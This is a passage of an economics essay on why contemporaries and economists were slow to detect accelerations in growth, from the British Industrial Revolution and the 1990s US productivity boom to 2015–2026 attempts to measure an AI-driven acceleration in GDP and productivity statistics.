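The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950) gave the harshest verdict, in a history of economics published after his death. In a passage that McCloskey quotes, he wrote that Malthus and Ricardo "lived at the threshold of the most spectacular economic development ever witnessed" but saw only cramped economies struggling for their daily bread. He thought they had failed to imagine what capitalism could do.

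Schumpeter used the word "vision" for the picture of the economy that an economist starts from, before building any theory. A vision could be wrong, and *Schumpeter's 'Vision' as Filter for his Evaluation of other Economists' Visions* points out that he spoke of one together with "all the errors that go with it". His own vision centred on the businessman. In 1926 he wrote that businesspeople enjoy a venture, want to win and hope to rise in society, so they keep trying new things even when they already have plenty of money. Ricardo's capitalist, by contrast, only moves his money to wherever it earns most.

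This helps explain why inventors have such a small role in Ricardo's theory. But Schumpeter was writing after more than a century of further growth, so he could judge a vision by how things had turned out.

McCloskey blames the economists' reliance on "blackboard propositions", such as that all resources are ultimately limited, rather than on "the evidence before their eyes". Their theories could handle changes of 5 or 10 percent, like the gains from new cotton mills or the losses from Napoleon's control of Europe, but the economists overlooked a doubling of income between 1780 and 1860. McCloskey compares them to an engineer who understands the forces that hold a parked jumbo jet together but fails to notice when it takes off.

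A doubling over eighty years is a rise of less than 0.9 percent a year, which weakens this comparison. The change Ricardo could see in any one year was small too, and he died halfway through the period. McCloskey's charge fits Mill much better, because Mill could look back on most of the doubling and still called diminishing returns the most important proposition in his subject.

Douglass North was more forgiving. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, he suggests that this century of change may matter more in historians' analyses than it did in reality. Incomes had been rising before Smith was born. There were already large cities and a few large factories, and mines had used steam engines for decades before Watt. The number of farm workers was still growing, so farming didn't look like a declining industry. North saw the changes as new in scale but not in character.

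North places the real revolution after 1850, when industry began to depend on science. He imagines that an ancient Greek transported to the England of 1750 would have found much that was familiar, but one who arrived two centuries later would have recognized almost nothing. Even the steamship spread slowly, and sailing ships still carried most of the world's bulk cargo in 1880, a century after Watt's steam engine. McCloskey reports that British steam power grew tenfold between 1870 and 1907, which fits North's dates.

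North's argument reasonably excuses contemporaries for not noticing faster growth, since it takes statistics to see that a familiar process is happening on a larger scale, but it does little to excuse those who were confident that growth would end. North does not fully excuse contemporaries either. In the same chapter, he says that the classical economists simply failed to understand what was going on around them.

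Mokyr calls the claim that contemporaries were unaware "simply and patently false". He argues that they wrote less about the Industrial Revolution than historians do because they did not know where it was leading. Anyone who reads only Smith, who wrote too early, Malthus, who cared most about population and farming, and Jane Austen, who lived in the south, will get a false impression. He adds that hardly anyone in the Roman Empire claimed to be living in "classical antiquity". This is a fair defence of people's knowledge of the machines, but the quotations he relies on, from Colquhoun and Owen, are mostly about cotton and steam and don't show that anyone knew how fast the whole economy was growing.

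### How much growth there was to miss

When Schumpeter wrote of spectacular development, he assumed that the economy was already transforming in Ricardo's lifetime. The first modern estimates, by Deane and Cole, supported him. Then, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, working separately, found much slower growth. Their results drew a good deal of criticism, according to Harley (2019) in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*. The table gives annual percentage growth in national income per head, from a comparison that Mokyr prints.

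| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

On Deane and Cole's figures, growth per head rose by more than a percentage point around 1800, in the middle of Ricardo's career. On Crafts's figures, it rose by about a third of a point, and most of the acceleration came after Ricardo's death, so if Crafts is right, there was little change for Ricardo to notice.

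McCloskey thinks the new figures are too low to believe. Crafts and Harley estimated productivity growth for the whole economy, subtracted the contribution of a few fast industries such as cotton, and found almost no growth left for the rest. This would mean makers of glass, chemicals, shoes, brass, toys and instruments hardly improved their methods, which contradicts what historians of those trades have found. National income also measures new products badly, and McCloskey thinks small workshops were producing them in great numbers. Some gains outside manufacturing were large too. Productivity in shipping grew by 2.3 percent a year, almost as fast as in cotton, and an index of freight rates and fares fell from about 200 after the Napoleonic Wars to 40 in the 1850s.

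Peter Temin reached a similar conclusion from trade records. Britain kept exporting linen, glass, buttons, soap, candles and paper, so Temin infers that those industries were becoming more efficient too. If only cotton, iron and a few others had improved, Britain should have specialized in those and imported its other manufactured goods.

Javier Cuenca challenged the estimates for cotton. He argued that cotton prices fell faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley had assumed, so a given value of sales represented more cloth. His correction doubled the growth of industrial output between 1770 and 1801, from 1.27 to 2.61 percent a year, but raised the growth of the whole economy only from about 1.0 to 1.4 percent. Mokyr shows that, with this correction, total output would have risen by 75 percent between 1760 and 1801 instead of 49 percent. Population rose by about 40 percent, so output per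 person rose by 25 percent on Cuenca's figures and by only 6 percent on the older ones. Crafts and Harley disputed his prices, replying that his prices implied cotton was a far larger part of British industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed.

The estimates of slow growth have held up fairly well. Harley says that, with some improvements, they are now part of the consensus. The series by Broadberry and colleagues puts growth per head between the 1780s and the 1830s at around half a percent a year, much closer to Crafts than to Deane and Cole. Crafts (2023), in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, redid the calculations with better data and again found that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate. McCloskey's complaint about new products is harder to dismiss, because no one can measure them well for this period. But McCloskey describes the whole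 dispute as a difference of emphasis, and accepts that a slow start explains why many economists could not see the change.

Harley adds a reason why people in Britain felt less of the growth than they might have expected from the mills. British manufacturers made so much cloth that they drove down its price around the world. By the late 1820s, a standard piece of printing calico cost about a fifth of what it had in the early 1780s, relative to other goods. From 1800 to 1850, the price of British exports fell by nearly half compared with the price of imports. Britain therefore had to export almost twice as much to buy the same quantity of foreign sugar or timber, and foreign customers received much of the benefit of its inventions. In theory a country can become poorer this way, though Britain did not. This makes Mill's remark that the machines had lightened nobody's toil a little easier to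 understand.

### Why a fast industry hardly moves the average

Even a revolution in cotton could not have made the national economy grow much faster at once. An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. Cotton's productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year. If cotton made up roughly 1 percent of national income in 1780 and 7 percent a generation later, it would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to national productivity growth at the earlier date (0.01 × 2.6) and about 0.18 points at the later one (0.07 × 2.6).

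The result is similar for all the modernizing industries together. Mokyr, using McCloskey's calculations, estimates that the traditional sector, which includes farming, building and most crafts, made up about 90 percent of the economy in 1760 and an average of 79 percent between 1780 and 1860. Productivity grew by about 0.6 percent a year in the traditional sector and 1.8 percent in the modern sector. Weighting these rates by each sector's share gives national productivity growth of 0.72 percent a year with the 1760 shares and 0.85 percent with the later ones. The modern sector's share roughly doubled, but this raised national productivity growth by just 0.13 percentage points.

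Mokyr uses an invented example to show how long the process takes. The modern sector starts with 10 percent of output and grows 4 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows 1 percent a year.

| Years since the start | Modern sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 21% | 1.6 |
| 50 | about a third | 2.0 |
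| 74 | half | 2.5 |

Each sector in this economy grows at a constant rate, and average growth speeds up only because the fast sector becomes a larger part of the whole. No year stands out as the start of a revolution. Mokyr thinks the numbers fit the British record rather well, and he finds it unsurprising that the effects on the whole economy took until 1830 or 1840 to appear.

The real division was less clear-cut, because new technology also helped people who worked in traditional ways. Mokyr points out that canals carried cheap bricks to builders who still used old methods, and that gaslight let craftsmen work longer hours. But these benefits also spread gradually, so they would not have produced a sudden jump.

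### How many years of data?

We can estimate how long a contemporary with perfect statistics would have had to wait to detect the change. Harvests, wars and credit crises make growth vary from year to year. The usual measure of this noise is the standard deviation. If it is 3 percentage points, growth is within 3 points of its average in about two years out of three. On Maddison's figures, growth in income per head rose from 0.26 percent a year before 1820 to 1.0 percent afterwards. This increase of 0.74 points is about a quarter of a 3-point standard deviation.

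Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but slowly. The typical error in an average over *T* years is the yearly noise, *s*, divided by the square root of *T*. Statisticians usually accept a change as real if it is at least 1.96 times as large as this error, because chance alone would produce such a gap only one time in twenty. If *d* is the change in the growth rate, the number of years needed is

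*T* = (1.96 × *s* / *d*)²

For Britain this gives (1.96 × 3 / 0.74)², or about 63 years. Someone who started watching in 1820 would have been sure in 1883, ten years after Mill's death.

This formula assumes that shocks are permanent. If a financial crisis lowers output by 3 percent, output grows from the lower level and never makes up the loss. Average growth then depends only on output at the start and end of the period, so an observer learns nothing more about the trend from the years in between.

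Now suppose that shocks fade at once, so that output is back on its trend line the year after a crisis. Every year then gives a fresh reading of where the line is, and its slope soon becomes clear. The error in a slope fitted through *T* yearly readings is about *s* × √12 / *T*^1.5, which leads to

*T* = cube root of (12 × 1.96² × *s*² / *d*²)

With the same numbers, the wait is about 9 years, and an observer would have been sure in 1829. (Here *s* is the distance of output from its trend, not the variation in yearly growth. If 3 points is the variation in growth, the distance from trend is only about 2.1 percent and the wait is 7 years.)

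Most real shocks lie between these extremes. If half of each shock persists into the following year, the same kind of calculation gives about 13 years. If nine-tenths persists, it gives about 26.

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested how shocks behaved in Broadberry's annual series, which they extended to 1913. They rejected the idea that shocks to income per head were permanent and concluded that the economy returned to its trend fairly quickly, which favours the shorter waits. Their results also make yearly noise of 3 points plausible. They found that the variance of yearly growth was 35 to 250 times that of trend growth, so its standard deviation was roughly 6 to 16 times as large. If yearly noise was 3 points, trend growth must have varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. This is about right, since trend growth in income per head stayed near zero for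 centuries and peaked at around 1.25 percent.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the noise and on whose growth figures one uses. It also repeats the calculation for cotton.

| What the observer watches | Change in growth, points | Assumed noise, points | Years needed if shocks are permanent | Years needed if they fade at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head from 1820, Maddison | 0.74 | 2 | 28 | 7 |
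| Income per head from 1820, Maddison | 0.74 | 3 | 63 | 9 |
| Income per head from 1820, Maddison | 0.74 | 4 | 112 | 11 |
| Income per head from 1800, Deane and Cole | 1.09 | 3 | 29 | 7 |
| Income per head from 1800, Crafts | 0.35 | 3 | 282 | 15 |
| Raw cotton from 1780 | 9.4 | 20 | 17 | 6 |

The dispute over growth rates greatly affects estimates of how soon people could have detected the acceleration around 1800. If shocks were permanent, Ricardo's generation could have detected it within thirty years on Deane and Cole's figures, but on Crafts's figures detection would have taken nearly three centuries.

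Mokyr reports that cotton output grew by 1.37 percent a year from 1700 to 1760 and that mills' consumption of raw cotton, all of it imported, grew by 10.8 percent a year from 1780 to 1800. The calculation assumes noise of 20 points, which is a deliberately high guess. Even so, anyone who followed the customs records would have become sure of a change sometime between 1786 and 1797. Arthur Young wrote of a revolution in spinning in 1788, and Combe wrote of one in 1789, so alert observers noticed about as early as the calculation suggests was possible. Some of the growth after 1780 was recovery from the American war, which would have made the evidence for a change look stronger than it was. After 1800 cotton consumption grew half as fast, at 5.4 percent a year, so by 1820 an observer might have thought that the boom was fading.

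These waits are underestimates for several reasons. After 63 years, an observer would have had only an even chance of passing the test, because random variation is as likely to hide part of the change as to exaggerate it. An 80 percent chance would require waiting about 129 years if shocks are permanent, or 12 years if they fade at once.

The formulas also assume the old growth rate is known. If shocks were permanent, an observer who had to estimate that rate from 120 years of equally noisy records would have needed 133 years of new data instead of 63. With fewer than 63 years of earlier records, no amount of later data would have been enough.

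Finally, growth rose gradually. In Mokyr's example, an observer who knew that the old economy grew by 1 percent a year, and who faced permanent shocks of 3 percentage points, would have needed about 68 years to be sure that growth had changed. By then the modern sector would have made up 45 percent of the economy.

Crafts and Mills's attempts to date the acceleration show how much hindsight helps. When they fitted straight trend lines to income per head, they found growth of 0.27 percent a year from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 percent after that. The increase is far larger than the margins of error, which were only 0.06 points. But they chose the years in which the lines bend by eye, starting from Broadberry's description of the whole period, and they had data up to 1913. They also tried a flexible trend, which lets growth change gradually and doesn't require anyone to pick a date. This method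 found no statistically significant difference in trend growth between any two periods. At the usual level of confidence, they could not even rule out that trend growth was zero in the middle of the nineteenth century. Crafts and Mills think it would be wrong to infer that growth might have been about to reverse, but a contemporary without the next sixty years of data would have found it much harder to dismiss that possibility.

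### The American speed-up of 1995

Modern economists still recognize changes in trend late, even though they have quarterly national accounts and formal tests for such changes. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize later that year for his work on growth, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers for decades, but output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s.

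*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews the most common explanations for this, including that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the economy and its capital. Their contribution to growth can be calculated in the same way as cotton's. *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?* (Gordon 2000) puts spending on computers at about 1.3 percent of the output of private business outside farming. Computer prices fell by 14.7 percent a year from 1987 to 1995. If that fall measures the improvement in making computers, they contributed about 0.013 × 14.7, or 0.19 percentage points a year, to national productivity growth.

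Growth in output per hour did speed up at the end of 1995, when computer prices began to fall twice as fast, by 31.2 percent a year. From then until the end of 1999, output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year, almost double its trend since 1972. Robert Gordon, a specialist in productivity, told a Senate committee's briefing in June 2000 that journalists had been the first to credit new technology for the boom, while economists were sceptical. By then leading academic experts had come to agree with the journalists, and Solow had admitted that his paradox was out of date.

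Gordon was only partly convinced. He attributed 0.54 points of the growth to an unusually strong business cycle, which left a trend of 2.28 percent, 0.81 points faster than before. Changes in how statisticians measured prices, and a slightly better-qualified workforce, explained 0.19 points of that acceleration. The other 0.62 points came from computers, about half from companies buying more of them and half from faster progress in making them and their chips. Outside the factories that made computers and other durable goods, the acceleration was only 0.05 points after the same corrections. So he thought Solow's paradox still held for most of the economy, including nearly all the places where people used computers.

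Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, reconstructed what economists believed at the time. They collected three sets of estimates of long-run growth in output per hour, from the Congressional Budget Office, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and a regular survey of professional forecasters. Each was published in January or February.

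| Estimated long-run growth, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In 1997, more than a year into the speed-up, all three estimates were at or below their 1995 levels. Only the Congressional Budget Office had raised its estimate much by early 1999, and then all three estimates jumped in 2000. Economists took a little over four years to accept the change.

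The formula for permanent shocks predicts almost exactly this delay. Edge and colleagues say that yearly noise in American productivity growth is about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. If the noise (*s*) equals the shift (*d*), the wait is 1.96², or just under 4 years. The wait rises with the square of *s*/*d*. British growth in 1820 had changed by only a quarter of the yearly noise, so the wait was sixteen times as long.

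The close match is partly luck, because the economists of the 1990s were also working with bad data. Government statisticians first reported that output per hour had grown by 0.7 percent in 1996. They raised this to 1.3 percent a year later, to 2.5 percent by January 1999 and to 2.7 percent by January 2000. Until 1998, the published figures showed no acceleration. In late 1999 the statisticians overhauled the national accounts, including how they measured output, which raised estimated growth for earlier years too.

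Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the forecasts. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of trend productivity growth 11.5 percent of the way towards the latest growth figure. If the estimated trend is 1.3 percent and productivity grows by 2.8 percent, the new estimate is 1.3 + 0.115 × 1.5, or about 1.5 percent. After a lasting jump in growth, the estimate rises by half of the jump in just under six years and by 90 percent of it in about nineteen.

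A rule that responds faster also mistakes more temporary swings for changes in trend. When Edge and colleagues nearly doubled the speed of adjustment, the estimates fluctuated more than the actual forecasts did. They also applied the slower rule to revised data instead of the figures available at the time, and its estimates then rose steadily through the late 1990s, without the dip of 1997 or the jump of 2000.

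Economists were no quicker to recognize bad news. American productivity growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. Academic economists did not agree that growth had slowed until the end of the decade.

Better statistical methods have not removed the delay. In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) built a model that accounts for revisions to official figures, but its real-time estimates of the trend still lag behind turning points. Revisions to old data account for part of the uncertainty, but the largest part disappears only as later years of growth come in. After twelve more years of data, about a quarter of the original uncertainty remains for the trend in output per hour, and more than a third for the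 trend in productivity measured against labour and capital together.

Official estimates of productivity growth in the 1990s were still changing a generation later. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated underlying productivity growth in 1999, measured against labour and capital, at 1.3 percent. After revisions published in 2021, the estimate was 2.6 to 2.7 percent.

By then the boom was long over. In 2022, Goto and colleagues found that trend growth in output per hour had peaked around 2001 and then fallen to about 1 percent a year. American economists had therefore accepted the speed-up about a year before it began to fade. In early 2004, when trend growth was already falling, the professional forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth to 2.6 percent, the highest in ten years.

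## Looking for an AI acceleration in economic statistics, 2015 to 2026

Economists took four years to notice the speed-up of 1995, and they had not agreed beforehand on what a speed-up would look like. The Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to define the signs of an AI speed-up in advance. Some computer scientists were predicting a "singularity", a point at which machines become so capable that growth speeds up without limit. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, final version in the *American Economic Journal*, 2021) proposed tests for it that anyone could repeat with published government statistics.

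### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus starts from the point that better computers need not make the whole economy grow faster. People still need food, which computing cannot replace, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth therefore depends largely on how easily computers can replace those other inputs.

Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms buy three times as much of it, they spend 50 percent more on computing, and it takes a larger share of their costs. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and its share shrinks. Economists call substitution "elastic" in the first case and "inelastic" in the second. With inelastic substitution, computing ends up nearly free but contributes very little to growth, because everything else in the economy limits growth.

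The growth of output is roughly a weighted average of the growth of its inputs:

growth of output = *α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Here *α* is capital's share of national income, and effective capital is the quantity of machines multiplied by their quality. If effective capital grows by 10 percent a year and the workforce is constant, output grows by 4 percent a year when *α* is 40 percent and by 8 percent when it is 80 percent. Investing the extra output in more machines then makes effective capital grow faster. The first step, multiplying capital's growth rate by its share, is the same calculation that shows how cotton slowly raised British growth as its share of the economy rose.

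Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between helping workers and replacing them. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

The 2017 revision of Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* simulates an economy with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10 percent a year, and mildly elastic substitution. After about 70 years, growth rises sharply. Wages also rise very rapidly, but workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Nordhaus drew tests from the model and applied them to American data.

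| Test | Why it should hold before a singularity | Result in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can replace labour elastically | Otherwise scarce labour keeps holding growth back | Unclear: the estimates are close to the dividing line |
| Productivity growth is rising | This is the theory's central prediction | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines do more of the work | Yes: by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
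| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Cheap, improving machines pile up | No: the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | They displace other kinds of equipment | Yes, though the share of computers themselves had fallen recently |
| Official statistics are hiding productivity gains | Price indices may miss improvements in technology | No: industries that use the technology showed no broad acceleration |

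The last test checks a claim made by people in Silicon Valley that a productivity boom was under way but statisticians could not see it. If a bank buys software that is much better than official figures suggest, the bank can do more with what look like the same inputs, so the missing improvement should show up in the bank's productivity. Nordhaus looked for such gains outside the technology industry and did not find them in data up to 2014.

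He also examined household spending in 89 categories going back to 1929. People spent a slightly shrinking share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which reduced average growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Average growth would have risen if they had spent a growing share on those goods.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share in the United States would reach that level around 2100, and the share of information capital would take more than a century to reach it. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

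The tests support only the narrower conclusion that no such acceleration was under way by the mid-2010s. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, but under his own theory, the process speeds up. His simulation also takes decades to reach extraordinary growth. An observer in the simulation's early years would have found much the same mix of negative and weakly positive results as he did, and would have been wrong to infer that an acceleration could never happen.

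The two positive tests compare sums of money, so unlike the others, they do not depend on anyone's estimate of how much better a computer has become. But capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher housing costs, and Nordhaus did not claim to know why it had risen.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns Nordhaus's exercise into a monthly one. The lab looks for an economic transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. It keeps three of his tests and adds other series, for a total of twelve indicators.

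The lab left out the ease of replacing labour because nobody can estimate it reliably from month to month, and hidden productivity because no regular figures for it exist. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because economists disagree about which way it should move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before a singularity. The lab thinks it might rise at first but would eventually fall, because machines able to work without people would produce more output per unit of capital.

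Researchers at the lab score each indicator the same way. They fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how much the indicator varies around it. They then simulate many alternative histories in which the trend stopped in 2010 and only the random variation continued. They classify the latest one-year average as strong evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th, contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise.

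The table gives the ratings of 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | What the lab observed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | Around its historical average | Neutral |
| Growth of productivity, measured against labour and capital | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
| Real interest rate on ten-year government debt | High, but not decisively unusual | Mild |
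| Capital's share of income | Still on its long upward trend | Strong |
| Capital's share of the price of electronics, through the whole supply chain | Flat or slightly falling | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | Below its peak earlier this century | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to levels of the early 2000s | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Rising since the pandemic | Mild |
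| Software and research as a share of all business capital | Still on its long upward trend | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | Around its historical average | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Slightly above its historical average | Mild |

The two supply-chain measures estimate the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, including the workers who made the parts and the machines. If that share reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making more machines with no human labour at any stage. Measured this way, the industry has not been moving in that direction.

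Like Smith, the lab watches interest rates. It expects explosive growth to push them up. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they earn a high return, and more productive machines would make borrowers willing to pay it. Interest rates are a more useful signal now than in Ricardo's time, when the law capped most lending rates at 5 percent.

The lab said it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". That is fair, although six of the twelve indicators were rated mild or strong and none was contradictory. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce about 2.4 mild or strong ratings on average, including 0.6 strong ones. But several indicators overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The lab also deliberately counted any trend that simply continued after 2010 as evidence, because a long rise in capital's share might be an early part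 of the process. Both strong ratings come from such trends, which began well before today's AI systems. All three measures of output and productivity were neutral.

An earlier version of *Tracking the economic singularity*, which called the project the Takeoff Tracker, rated interest rates neutral. Phil Trammell, an economist at the lab, wrote that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in economy-wide data.

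### Building AI and benefiting from it

Building data centres can make an economy grow faster even if nobody has yet found a good use for them. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff note of 17 July, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to separate growth due to building data centres from growth due to using AI. They collected public data on each stage through which they expected AI to affect the economy: AI becomes more capable and cheaper to run, then firms invest in it and begin to use it, and only later do productivity and employment change across the economy.

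The first two stages were moving rapidly. AI systems were completing longer and longer programming tasks, spending on data centres was booming, and more firms said they used AI, though surveys suggested that most used it lightly. The third stage was much less visible. Productivity grew faster in information, finance and professional services, the industries most exposed to AI, than in the rest of the economy. But it had already been growing faster there, and the gap had not clearly widened.

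Soto and colleagues therefore described the economy as being in a "buildout phase". They would suspect a broader change if that gap widened, if productivity gains began to accompany investment, or if there was a lasting shift in employment in the exposed occupations. These are useful signs because a construction boom alone would not produce most of them.

Even the boom added less to American growth than the amount spent on it. GDP (gross domestic product) counts only what is produced inside a country. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and statisticians subtract the imports. The purchase adds nothing to American GDP until someone uses the servers to produce something. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study, finds that imported hardware greatly reduces the net contribution of AI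 investment. It projects that data centres will add more later, when they sell computing and AI services.

Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centres and computer equipment still contributed meaningfully to growth in 2025 and early 2026, though the contribution swung widely from quarter to quarter as imports came in. Their estimate includes some spending unrelated to AI, because the national accounts don't list AI spending separately.

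### A sector that grows 2,600 percent a year

AI may also already be producing a great deal that the statistics miss. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey attempted the first estimate of total AI production in the United States. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada, which published the paper.

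Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is the value of what it makes minus the value of those imports. Since companies do not publish most of the figures, they start from the electricity that data centres use, work out how many chips it could run, and multiply by the hourly rent for each type of chip.

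| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to develop and train AI | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity and labour | 4.2 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

AI GDP grew by about 145 percent each year. In 2025 it was $250 billion, but that was still only about 0.8 percent of the American economy, close to cotton's share of the British economy in 1780.

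The much larger growth figure comes from adjusting for quality. Korinek and McKelvey found that the price per unit of text of the cheapest AI model at each level of performance on standard tests fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, which cancelled part of the saving. After allowing for that, the price of a given quality of AI output fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier.

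Suppose a company spends $1,000 in one year on answers that cost $1 each. The next year the same answers cost about 6 cents each, and the company spends $2,420, in line with the growth of AI spending. It now gets nearly 39,000 answers instead of 1,000. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the real output of all AI services grew at the same rate, about 39-fold a year. More and faster chips explain only a threefold rise in computing. Most of the rest comes from better software, which Korinek and McKelvey also conclude in a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* The output of AI training grew almost ninefold, and combining training with services gives growth in real AI GDP of 2,658 percent in 2025.

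In 2023 dollars, this would make AI GDP $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the American economy. Yet Americans' incomes plainly did not double. The figure values AI answers at their earlier, higher price, but nobody would have bought so many at that price. British customs officers produced a similar distortion by valuing cotton cloth at fixed prices long after it had become cheap.

The tests behind the adjustment also may not measure usefulness well. A model that matches last year's best scores at a sixteenth of the price is a real improvement, but many people use powerful models for trivial jobs. Korinek and McKelvey also had to guess some important quantities. For example, they assumed that computing was split equally between developing AI and serving customers. They think growth would remain extraordinary under other reasonable assumptions, which seems right, since spending alone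 more than doubled each year.

Most of this growth would not appear in GDP even if statisticians accepted every adjustment. When a law firm pays for AI, the payment is a cost of producing legal services, and GDP counts only the final service. If the AI helps the firm handle more cases, that gain should appear in the output of law firms. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if the quality gains passed straight into final goods and services, those gains would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these numbers as an upper bound.

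Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that today's GDP figures are badly wrong. Earlier researchers looked for hidden gains from the internet and found real ones, but they were too small to explain weak productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because it may replace human labour instead of assisting it. Buyers would then compare AI's price with a worker's wage, the price might fall more slowly, and growth in AI output could show up abruptly in GDP.

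Until then, much of the benefit goes to customers as lower prices, as it did when British mills made cloth cheaper for the rest of the world. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) adds that quality adjustment has limits because GDP measures market transactions.

### Did American productivity speed up in 2025?

The clearest public disagreement was about output per hour. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, argued that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, roughly double its average over the previous decade, and that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. He had long held that a major technology raises measured productivity little until firms have reorganized around it.

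Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thought that AI investment had added almost nothing to American GDP growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment was imported. This does not directly conflict with Brynjolfsson's claim, which was about how much people could produce in an hour rather than the effect of the construction boom.

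The Bureau of Labor Statistics published official figures for all of 2025 on 5 March. *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.2 percent higher on average in 2025 than in 2024, and 2.8 percent higher in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. Brynjolfsson's number was close to the second measure, which is more up to date but depends heavily on two individual quarters.

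Less than three weeks later, the bureau revised both figures down, to 2.1 and 2.5 percent, as FloorDaily reported in *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The annual average was still 2.1 percent in the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). For all businesses, including farms, annual productivity growth fell from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025, the year that Brynjolfsson described as a take-off.

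Productivity growth rose modestly, from 1.5 percent a year in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019 to 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026. But 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947, and the newer cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

The figures for 2026 were erratic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the first quarter at an annual rate of 0.8 percent. Quartz (2026) reported a cut to 0.3 percent in June, and in August the bureau raised the figure back to 0.8 percent. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter. In the third, it grew at 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But productivity that quarter was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

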